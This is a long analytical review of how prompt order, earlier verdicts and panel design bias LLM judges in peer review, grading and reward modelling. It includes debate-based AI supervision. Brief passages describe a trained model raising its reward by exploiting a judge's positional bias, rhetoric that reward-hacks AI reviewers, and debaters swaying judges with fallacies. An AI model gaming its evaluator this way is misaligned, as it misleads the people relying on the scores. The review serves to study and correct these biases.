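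If recency causes the pattern, moving the appendix to the front should reduce criticisms of it and increase criticisms of the main text, which would then come last. If the appendix's length and errors cause the pattern, the counts should stay about the same. A third version could leave the appendix at the end but rename "Appendix B" as "Section 7". Human reviewers would probably criticise the renamed section more, since they expect more of the main text. If the models' criticisms didn't change, the label would have no effect on them, as Ghosh and colleagues suspect.

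## Does what the judge has already written bind its verdict?

A judge's own words become part of its input and can make its later verdicts hard to change. An explanation written after the score can't improve it, and a judge shown its earlier reasoning tends to stick to it, whether it was right or wrong.

Let x be the prompt, s the score and r the reasons. Because the model predicts each token from the text so far, the probability of a complete review is one of these products, depending on the order:

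score first: P(s | x) × P(r | x, s)

reasons first: P(r | x) × P(s | x, r)

When the score comes first, the term for s doesn't include r, so the model gives its reasons only after the score is set. An operator can choose this order by accident. *BoRP* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but the required output format puts the score first. A model that doesn't reason before it answers therefore has to write the score before it has formulated any rationale.

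### Score first or reasons first

The early studies used models that are now several generations old. In *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to score machine-written stories from 0 to 100. When it gave reasons first, its scores were lower and closer together, and their rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.499 to 0.472. The reasons were similar and mostly negative for every story, so they did little to help the model distinguish the stories.

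The drop in correlation may instead be due to a difference in sampling. The higher figure comes from runs in which the model always chose the most likely token, and the lower one from averaging five random samples. With random sampling and no reasons, the correlation was 0.476, so giving reasons first didn't help, but it may not have hurt either.

In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had four OpenAI models rate 25 sets of flawed dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The table shows the average scores for three of the models with one output format.

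| Model | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

The fourth model, a later GPT-3.5 Turbo, raised its score from 5.49 to 7.66 with another format when the reasons came first. Three of the four models therefore became stricter, as ChatGPT had with the stories. One likely cause is a rule in the prompt that prioritized the number of issues over their impact, because a model that has just listed the issues can count them. In a smaller test on one set of dialogues, removing the special rules lowered most scores and reduced the differences between the orders.

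The later GPT-4 gave higher scores when it had to add reasons afterwards than when it gave only a score. The reasons can't have caused this, since they came after the score, but the request for them could have, because it was already in the prompt. A fair test of order should therefore ask for reasons in both conditions. The study had no sound dialogues and no human ratings, so it shows a change in strictness but not whether the scores became more accurate.

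Studies that did measure accuracy disagree. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) reports better results on 85% of its measures when the analysis came first. When the rating came first, it sometimes didn't match the reasons that followed.

Stahl, Biermann and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, found a smaller benefit from explaining first when a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model graded school essays. Agreement with human graders (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.513 when the score came before the explanation and 0.533 when the score came after. With feedback for the pupil instead of an explanation, the figures were 0.517 and 0.527. But the model reached 0.529 when it gave only a score, so explaining first was barely better than not explaining. The researchers compared the best prompt they had found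 for each arrangement, so the prompts differed in wording and role as well as order.

Other researchers found no benefit from putting the score last, or found that putting it first worked better. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) cites a 2023 comparison by Chiang and Lee that found no significant difference between the two orders. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 judge agreed better with human annotators when the score came first. This order also let the researchers stop the output after the score, which cut its length from about 150 tokens to 10.

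*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) compared fact-checking with the justification before the verdict and after it. Putting the justification first raised accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% for Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it from 89.5% to 88.0% for Qwen3 8B. These results give no general reason to expect a more accurate score when the justification comes first. Studies that measured strictness found a larger effect, but they used only OpenAI models from 2023.

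### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model generates reasoning about the work before it writes either the score or the explanation. When Laddha and colleagues limited their judges to ten tokens, the models that always reason ran out of tokens before giving a verdict. Asking such a model to put its score first therefore changes only the order of the final answer.

Tests on related tasks suggest that this order should matter less. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), models did worse on mathematics problems when they had to fill in a fixed format before they had finished reasoning, unless they had capacity to spare. The affected models recovered when they could reason freely first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that small Qwen3 judges were more accurate with their reasoning mode on.

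Reasoning before the verdict seems to matter most for weaker judges. The study *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* removed the explanation that judges normally wrote first. On hard pairs of answers, weaker models such as Qwen3 30B became much less consistent, while DeepSeek V3 and a few other strong models stayed stable or improved slightly.

Newer models can still commit themselves too early in their visible answers. In *The Format Tax* (2026), GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast attempted logic puzzles with and without a required output format. Without one, the models often started with a table and filled it in before working through all the constraints, and early mistakes led to more. Structured formats, including one with a separate field for reasoning, raised accuracy by 4 to 13 points. A review form that starts with a row of scores could cause the same problem if the judge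 hasn't already reasoned about the paper.

None of these experiments tested whether a reasoning judge scores differently when it gives its score after its explanation instead of before. The expectation that the order has little effect on such a judge is therefore based on how these models work and on results from other tasks.

### Replaying an earlier answer

In October 2026, Ni also tested how a model's earlier answer affects its response to advice, using the same model and settings as in the placement experiment. The model first answered the 100 questions that it got right only some of the time. It then saw each question again, followed by a sentence such as "Another participant says the answer is B", with or without an argument.

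In some conditions, Ni put the model's first reasoning and answer between the question and the advice. It appeared either as the model's own previous turn or, word for word, as another participant's solution. The table shows how often the model gave up a correct first answer after wrong advice, and how often it corrected a wrong first answer after correct advice.

| Shown before the advice | Right answers lost: bare claim | Right answers lost: false argument | Wrong answers corrected: bare claim | Wrong answers corrected: true argument |
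|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.6% | 40.2% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| First answer, as the model's own | 1.9% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| First answer, as someone else's | 1.0% | 16.1% | 44.8% | 80.0% |

Seeing its correct answer again protected the model almost completely against a bare claim and halved the damage from a false argument. This worked about as well when Ni attributed the answer to someone else, so most of the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the answer as its own. An extra turn of filler text, such as "Let me think about this carefully", gave no clear protection, so the content of the replayed answer seems to matter. Replaying the full reasoning protected better against a false argument than replaying the conclusion alone.

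The same replay made wrong answers much harder to correct. When the correction was a bare claim, the success rate fell from 80% to 23%. Even without advice, the model corrected itself less often when it saw its earlier answer (8.5% of the time instead of 21.4%), which accounts for part of this drop. After subtracting these rates, Ni estimates a drop of 40 points (95% interval 15 to 64). When the correction came with a true argument, the estimated drop is only 7 points and could easily be chance.

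### The cost of standing by a review

Similarly, a judge is less likely to change its verdict in response to an author's rebuttal if its own review is still in the conversation, whether the verdict is mistaken or the author merely insists that it is.

Ni's figures can be used to estimate when this protection is worth its cost. Suppose that a judge's verdicts are right with probability p and that authors contest all of them with bare claims. Keeping the review in view saves 27.6 − 1.9 = 25.7 of every hundred right verdicts and prevents the correction of 80.2 − 23.3 = 56.9 of every hundred wrong ones. The two balance when

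25.7 × p = 56.9 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 69%. Below that accuracy, the judge would end up with more correct verdicts if it didn't see its earlier review. If the authors always give arguments, the same calculation puts the balance at about 55%. These thresholds come from one model answering multiple-choice questions, so they illustrate the trade-off and aren't estimates for peer review.

Authors with a valid objection benefit from explaining it in full. When the model could see its own wrong answer, adding a true argument to the claim raised the correction rate from 23.3% to 71.4%. But a false argument overturned 20.5% of the model's correct answers even when the model could see its original reasoning, compared with 1.9% for a bare claim. A judge that changes its mind after a detailed rebuttal may therefore have recognised a mistake or been persuaded by a false argument.

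### Several scores in one output

Earlier scores can also influence later ones within a single review. In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in one output. Its scores for coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and consistency (whether the facts match the article) correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

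That comparison doesn't prove that the coherence score caused the consistency score. Both scores might reflect the same general impression of a summary, even when GPT-4 gives them in separate outputs. Stureborg and colleagues therefore moved the coherence score to each of the four positions, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The score's correlation with expert ratings was 0.400 in first place, 0.391 in second, 0.359 in third and 0.368 in last. This fits the idea that earlier scores interfere with later ones, but the effect is small and was measured on an old model.

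A more recent study, *RPC-Bench* (2026), had a similar result. It used GLM-4-Plus to judge answers to questions about research papers, and found that scoring each quality separately limited the effect of any one score that was far off. As described above, the order in which a prompt lists the criteria also affects scores in newer models, possibly in part because earlier scores influence later ones.

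### A run of earlier verdicts

When a model judges many items in one conversation, its earlier verdicts stay in its input. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested the effect on 12 models with three yes-or-no questions: whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 other judgements, which were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. The earlier judgements changed the majority verdict over ten runs in 15.3% of cases. Random variation probably explains only a small part of this, because repeated runs without history agreed about 97% of the time.

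The direction of the change is less clear. Temkit concludes that a run of verdicts pulls the next one the same way, and that "no" pulls harder than "yes". But the paper defines its bias score as

P(target answer with history) − P(target answer without history)

where the target is "yes" after mostly "yes" verdicts and "no" otherwise. The average score was −0.113 after mostly "no", −0.101 after an even mix and +0.053 after mostly "yes". By this definition, "no" became 11 points less likely after a run of "no" and 10 points less likely after an even mix, and "yes" became 5 points more likely after a run of "yes".

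All three histories would then have made the judges more lenient, since "yes" was the favourable answer to every question. The paper's examples fit this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five comments in all ten runs without history, but accepted them in all ten runs when the history was mostly "no" verdicts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but not that later verdicts tend to go the same way as earlier ones.

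On average, five earlier judgements had as much effect as 50. Temkit put five judgements that were mostly "no" at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation of 50, with an even mix in the other places. The average bias scores for two small models were almost the same in each case. Replacing an even mix of judgements with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, made the shift much smaller. The effect therefore seems to come mainly from the presence of earlier verdicts, not from their order or the length of the conversation.

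The shift was about twice as large on items where the model's verdict already varied between runs, so in a batch of papers, the borderline ones would be affected most. Temkit limited answers to 100 tokens and turned off or minimised reasoning in the two Gemini models, so a judge that reasons at length about each paper might be less affected.

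## What do order effects do to AI peer review and oversight?

Many order effects measured so far are a few tenths of a point on a rating scale. Whether a shift of that size matters depends on how people use the score and whether other reviews correct or repeat the shift.

### From a small shift to a decision

Suppose a judge's scores follow a normal curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6, which is 16% of them. If a new prompt order adds 0.3 points to every score, the conference accepts 24% of the same papers, about 50% more than before.

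The damage is greater when scores lie close together. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold of 5.5, the conference again accepts 16% of papers without the shift, but 34% with it. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that language models used a narrower part of the scale than human reviewers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives an extreme case. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear accepts 6.8, while two open models that read only the text gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. For those models, a shift of 0.3 points would be larger than the whole difference between the groups.

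If a conference accepts a fixed share of papers, a shift that affects every paper's score equally doesn't change which ones are accepted, because the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the prompt order differs between papers, for instance because a software upgrade moved the instructions halfway through the reviewing period. Suppose half the papers gain 0.3 points this way, scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the conference accepts the top quarter. It then accepts about 30% of the favoured half and 20% of the other half.

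Small score differences have accompanied different outcomes at real conferences. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of ICLR in which AI-assisted reviews scored the same paper about 0.14 points higher than human reviews did and raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%. That difference came from who wrote the review, not from prompt order.

The choice of model can matter far more than either. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models rated the same 150 papers. The strictest rated 7% of them weak accept or higher, while three others gave that rating to 96% to 99%. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026) had four models review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. Depending on the model, 17.5% to 100% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection. An operator who fixes the order of the prompt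 but takes the acceptance threshold from another model therefore leaves the larger source of error uncorrected.

Judges also produce scores for training other models. In *PaperCritic* (2026), researchers trained an AI reviewer by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Part of the reward came from models that scored whether each criticism was sound and substantive. Some training methods compare several outputs for the same input and learn only from the differences:

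advantage of an output = its reward − average reward of the group

A shift in the judge's rewards cancels if it is the same for every output, such as an extra 0.3, but not if it depends on what the output contains or how it is ordered. For example, a judge might criticise passages more because they come late, a possibility the appendix study left open. A model trained on that judge's scores could then raise its reward by moving weak material earlier without improving it.

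Pairwise judges pose a similar risk. The hypothetical judge with a 0.3-point bonus for the first slot picked the first of two equally good answers 62% of the time. If the training software always puts the newer model's answer first, the data will show a 62 to 38 preference for that model's style, and training will reinforce it. If the software randomises the order, the bonus only adds noise to the labels, which largely averages out over thousands of training examples.

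### How much a single review varies

These shifts have to be compared with the variation between reviews of the same paper in the same order. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports an experiment in which Zongrui Yang and a team at the University of Auckland collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, repeating each review ten times under identical conditions. The steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for just over 30%. All ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

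Ten identical scores is a demanding test, though Voss treats the 56.5% as a failure at a reviewer's most basic task. A model that gave each paper its usual score in 94.5% of runs would pass only 57% of the time. Over four runs, it would pass 80% of the time, so figures from tests of different lengths are hard to compare. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs to 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. The task also differed, because the judges there graded AI agents' research against detailed rubrics.

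An experimenter who wants to detect an order effect needs the disagreement between two runs, which the Auckland figure only limits to a range. Suppose that each of the 43.5% of papers whose score changed moved between two neighbouring whole numbers. If one run in ten differed, 9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree. If the runs split five to five, 25 of the 45 do. Over all papers, two runs would then disagree

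- at least 43.5% × 9/45 = 8.7% of the time
- at most 43.5% × 25/45 = 24.2% of the time

Someone who reviewed each paper once with the role first and once with the role last could therefore see the score change on up to a quarter of the papers even if the order had no effect.

This kind of noise makes an order effect much harder to detect on one paper than in an average over many. Under the same assumption, a single score has a random error of about 0.20 to 0.33 points. The average difference between two orders over 200 papers would have a standard error of only 0.02 to 0.03 points, so an average shift of 0.3 would be easy to detect. An author who received a 5 instead of a 6 still couldn't tell whether the order or chance caused the difference.

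### Averaging removes noise but not a shared shift

A conference might hope to solve both problems by averaging several reviews. Let a judge's score for a paper be

score = quality + shared shift + random noise

where the shared shift is the same for every judge. Averaging n judges divides the random noise by √n but leaves the shift alone. With noise of 1 point and a shift of 0.3, the results are as follows. The total is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

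| Judges averaged | Random noise | Shared shift | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Ten judges are much better than one, but adding more helps much less. Going from ten to 100 removes two thirds of the remaining noise but only about a quarter of the total error. The average also looks more certain than it is. With 100 judges, the margin of error calculated from the scores is about 0.2 points either way, but the average is wrong by 0.3.

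The calculation fits repeated runs of one model best, since each run receives the same prompt in the same order. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Code graded 15 handwritten university exams twice, a week apart. The two sets of grades correlated at 0.96 with each other, slightly higher than either did with the human grader's. Both were too generous, so a second run would have reassured the university without correcting the grades. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) measured the effects of rewriting a paper's rhetoric using either one GPT-5 mini review or the average of three. Using three reviews instead of one changed the differences between positive and negative rewrites by only 0.025 points on average.

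*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) separates the two kinds of error well, because averaging runs improved the ranking of papers a little but did not correct the model's leniency, which needed a different threshold. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, rated about 230 papers from their abstracts. Averaging five runs instead of one raised the rank correlation from 0.396 to 0.482. But with a fixed threshold of 6, agreement beyond chance was 0.046 with either one run or five, presumably because the model rated nearly every paper above the threshold. Choosing a threshold that rejected about the right share of papers raised agreement to 0.288 with a single run.

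Averaging scores from several different models may reduce order effects more than averaging several runs of one model, because order effects don't always go in the same direction. When the judges compared answers on JudgeBench, GPT-4.1 mini favoured the first slot and Gemini 3 Flash favoured the second. In a panel of ten models, if an order raises the scores of five judges by 0.3 and lowers those of the other five by 0.3, the shifts cancel in the average. The panel's average may therefore shift less than a single model's score, but confirming that the shifts cancel requires measuring each judge in both orders.

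### Panels of AI reviewers

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, December 2026) tested how much independent judgement such a panel offers. Eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. The researchers compared the results with the human record at four stages: independent review, rebuttal, discussion and the area chair's decision.

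Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' scores did, but the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as humans' errors, and their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

A standard formula connects the correlation of errors to the value of a panel. If the errors of n equally good judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth

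n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With eight judges and a ρ of 0.3, that is 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6, within the range that Wei and colleagues found. The match is rough, because human reviewers' errors are also somewhat correlated. But the formula explains why adding more models helps so little. With a ρ of 0.3, two judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, eight are worth 2.6, and no number of them could be worth more than 3.3.

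Rebuttal and discussion didn't make the models independent. They moved together, and their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) adds that their ratings became closer after they read each other's reviews, but no more consistent with human assessments. The researchers also had nine AI systems act as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews.

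That last comparison favours the human reviews, since the conference had used them to reach its decision. The real decisions are also an unreliable standard. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS in which a second committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that the first accepted. The count of missed weaknesses is similarly limited because, according to Newsroom America, the main measure excludes problems that only the AI reviewers raised. The correlation of errors is harder to dismiss, but some of the apparent shared errors could reflect qualities of the paper that the models noticed and the human reviewers overlooked.

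*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, independent random errors would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The study doesn't show that prompt order caused these correlations, and models can share errors for many other reasons, such as similar training data. Order effects could add to the correlation if every reviewer is given the paper, the criteria and the other reviewers' opinions in the same order. To measure how much they add, researchers would have to give half the panel a different order and see whether the correlation falls.

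AI reviewers' scoring errors may also be more alike than their errors in finding specific mistakes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and recorded which ones each review system caught. Detections by two of the best systems had a correlation of only 0.27 overall, and about 0.04 for errors in citations and numbers. Running both would catch many mistakes that one of them alone would miss. The two systems differ in design as well as prompts, which may be why they complement each other better than eight models that fill in the same review form.

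### Why AI reviews can still be good

Other results from 2026 are much more favourable to AI reviewers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 expert reviews of 124 papers at Harvard. The human reviews came from a service that pays specialists to help academics improve their drafts, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated their review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search.

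GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged which review was better, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews did better on every measure, by wide margins. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the AI judge just preferred that style. They didn't measure whether authors who followed the AI reviews wrote better papers.

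The largest deployment so far was at AAAI-26, an AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a custom system that wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers, in under a day and for less than a dollar per paper. Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses about AI and human reviews, on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. But they considered the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors.

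The respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came from the AI, so the survey is weaker evidence than a blind comparison. Some of its answers still fit the panel study. Among the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught.

These findings are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues because the tasks differ. The Harvard comparison was about the quality of the written review, and the AAAI reviews contained no score or recommendation. A reader can use the good points in a review and ignore the bad ones, so a review with eight useful criticisms and two mistaken ones may be very helpful. But if the two mistaken criticisms lowered a score by a point, an editor can't correct for that from the score alone. Turner (2026) similarly argues in *AI Reviews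 Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that AI reviews can be used to improve a paper, but that the decision to publish still needs an accountable editor.

The number of AI reviewers differs too. AAAI added one AI review to at least two human ones, without replacing any human reviewers. A first AI reviewer can add a great deal if its errors differ from those of the humans, but an eighth mostly repeats the errors of the other seven. Wei and colleagues also found that individual models were as good as individual humans at scoring, so the disagreement with the Harvard result is more about panels and decisions than about single reviews.

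Order effects should therefore do less harm to a written review than to a score, because a slightly harsher tone does not push a paper below a cutoff for rejection. Only 13.8% of the committee members at AAAI reported that the AI review changed their evaluation of the paper. But order may still influence which flaws a review mentions. The AAAI system examined each paper in five stages, from its story to its significance, with each stage receiving the results of all earlier ones. A mistaken finding in the first stage could affect the other four, much as one score can influence the next in a single output. The system also criticised and revised its own draft, which may catch some of these mistakes.

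### Speaking order in debate

*Debate* is a proposed method for supervising capable AI systems. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may know less than either of them, picks the winner. The method relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. The models argue in turn, so one speaks first and the other usually speaks last.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The sides took turns speaking, three times each, to present the facts, then argue, then rebut. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two.

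A judge who always believed the first speaker would therefore be right in half of the stories. But this design can't show how much speaking first helps, because each story kept the same order in all its debates. If judges did better in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, those stories might just have been easier. Some stories may have been especially misleading, because Liu and colleagues chose as the innocent suspect the person readers of the original puzzle most often thought guilty.

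Liu and colleagues set out to test whether tricks such as jargon, verbosity and fallacies sway judges, not whether speaking order does. They applied each trick to the first speaker in some debates and to the second in others, so a general preference for the first speaker can't explain their main result, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the trick (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). To measure the effect of speaking order itself, they would have had to run every story in both orders.

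Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested the effect of speaking order in debates among models. Each team had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. The models took turns for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers decided the result. The researchers ran every debate twice, once with the strong model speaking first and once with it speaking last, using ten combinations of models and 798 multiple-choice questions. They then counted how often the team adopted the strong model's answer on questions where the strong and weak models had given different answers on their own.

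The strong model had substantially less influence when it spoke last, and the team's answers were less accurate. Xu, Hooi and Qiao call this a first-speaker bias. Part of it may be pressure from a majority, because a strong model that speaks last sees the answers of two weaker models, which often agree, before giving its own, whereas one that speaks first doesn't see them until the second round. A debate between one strong and one weak model would separate the effect of speaking order from that of majority pressure.

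Speaking first in a debate also differs from appearing first in a prompt. Xu, Hooi and Qiao cite a 2026 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues rearranged opinions that models had written independently, and the later opinions had more influence. In a live debate, the first speaker changes what everyone else writes, so its influence continues even if the judge attends more to the latest message. Shuffling a finished transcript can measure the judge's preference for a position in the order, but measuring the advantage of speaking first requires running the whole debate again.

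The first speaker's advantage may fade in a longer exchange. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) ran debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent in all six possible orders. When a partisan agent spoke first, all the agents' early statements leaned towards its party on abortion, climate change and gun violence. By the closing remarks, it made little difference whether an opinionated or a neutral agent had started. Perhaps the first speaker's effect lasted in the team debates but not here because these agents expressed attitudes instead of answering questions with a correct answer.

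Shorter debates leave less room for speaking order to matter. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic task, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the judge's performance, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. The critique helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In two pairings of models where debate had no effect, the judge checked the work far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the criticism as testimony instead of verifying it.

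## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

Showing a judge the same material in several orders is the best-tested correction for order effects, but it multiplies the number of model calls. Most corrections that need fewer calls change only the prompt, and researchers have seldom tested them on judges that look for faults.

| Correction | Calls per verdict | Tested on finding faults? |
|---|---|---|
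| Both orders of two items | 2 | Yes, on research designs |
| Several orders of a rubric | 3 to 10 | No, only on scoring stories and summaries |
| Warning about order | 1 | No, only on general answers, stories and summaries |
| Separate call for each item | 1 per item | Yes, on research designs, with worse results |
| First verdict before the judge sees earlier scores | 2 | No, an inference from multiple-choice tests |
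| Role or instructions before and after the paper | 1 | No, an inference from other tasks |
| Panel of repeated runs that must all agree | 1 per run | Yes, on the output of AI tools for schools |
| Change to the model itself | 1, after retraining | No |

### Counterbalancing two answers

*Counterbalancing* means showing the same items in every order, or in reversed orders, and combining the verdicts. Take the simple judge from earlier, which estimates that answer X is better than answer Y by d and adds a bonus b to whichever comes first. Its estimate of X's lead is d + b when X comes first and d − b when Y does, so the average is

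((d + b) + (d − b)) / 2 = d

Averaging the results from both orders cancels the bonus for coming first only if that bonus is the same in both orders. Let d be X's lead over Y without any bonus. If X gains 0.5 from coming first and Y gains only 0.1, the average is d + 0.2, so X keeps an unfair advantage of 0.2.

Counterbalancing also does not remove the judge's random noise. Suppose X is better by 0.2, the position bonus is 0.3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A single call in a randomly chosen order picks X about 58% of the time. Averaging one call in each order removes the bias but still picks X only about 61% of the time.

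This kind of averaging requires scores or probabilities. If the judge returns only a winner, the operator needs a rule for when the two orders disagree, and a common one is to record a tie. On a test where one answer in each pair is better, this rule lowers accuracy by half the flip rate, because a single call would pick the better answer in half of the flipped pairs, while a tie is always wrong.

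### Nine strategies on five judges

Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt, on models current in early 2025. The table shows how often five judges agreed with human preferences on 400 pairs of chat answers from MT-Bench. In the last column, the judge saw the answers in both orders, reasoned step by step and scored each answer on five criteria. Both strategies that swapped the answers recorded a tie when the two orders gave different verdicts.

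| Judge | Plain prompt (1 call) | Swap (2 calls) | Reasoning first (1 call) | Swap, criteria and reasoning (2 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Soumik tested 20 combinations of judge and strategy, so a few would look significant by chance. After correction for this, the gains from the combined strategy remained significant for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's gain from reasoning alone remained significant in only one of the paper's two statistical tests. No gain remained significant for the other three judges, although the study could easily have missed improvements of less than four or five points.

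Some of these gains may come from the tie rule. The human raters called 24% of the pairs a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 4% a tie with the plain prompt, 13% after a swap, and 16% with the combined strategy. This increase brought it closer to the human raters, whether or not it had become better at picking winners. Claude's gain has a different source, because its ties fell from 24% with the plain prompt to 12% with the combined strategy.

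Swapping with the tie rule lowered agreement for all five judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The losses ranged from 1.5 to 11.1 points, and those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remained significant after statistical correction. GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points suggests that about 22% of its verdicts flipped. Having the judge reason before giving a verdict, which takes only one call, raised Claude's agreement on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0%. When a judge has to say which of two papers contains an error, an operator should therefore send cases where the verdict changes with the order to another judge or a person instead of recording a tie.

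The choice of model affected the cost more than the number of calls did. With the combined strategy, Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 1.5 cents and agreed with people slightly less often. The strategy did little to reduce other biases. For example, Claude's preference for formatted text was 0.68 with the plain prompt and 0.73 with the combined strategy.

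If people can check only some of the verdicts, the operator needs to know which ones are doubtful. Ba and colleagues calculate a risk score from how divided a panel of judges is, how poorly each judge's confidence fits the other judges' verdicts, and how much the verdicts change after a swap or a change of rubric. On a set of chat comparisons, the panel's majority verdict was wrong on 34.3% of all pairs, but on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk. The best of four simpler scores reduced the error rate to 22.2%. The extra precision requires 34 calls per pair, one from each of 17 judges in each of two conditions.

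### Longer lists and rubrics

A list of n items has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), but rotation uses only n of them. The operator moves the first item to the end, asks again and repeats this until every item has occupied every position once. Adding the reverse of each rotation doubles the number of prompts.

| Items | All orders | Rotations | Rotations and their reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
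| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 20 |

Rotation cancels a fixed preference for any position, but it keeps most neighbours together. If a weak paper makes the next one look good, that next paper will benefit in nearly every rotation. Some balanced designs solve this without extra calls. For four items, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each item in every position once and directly after every other item once.

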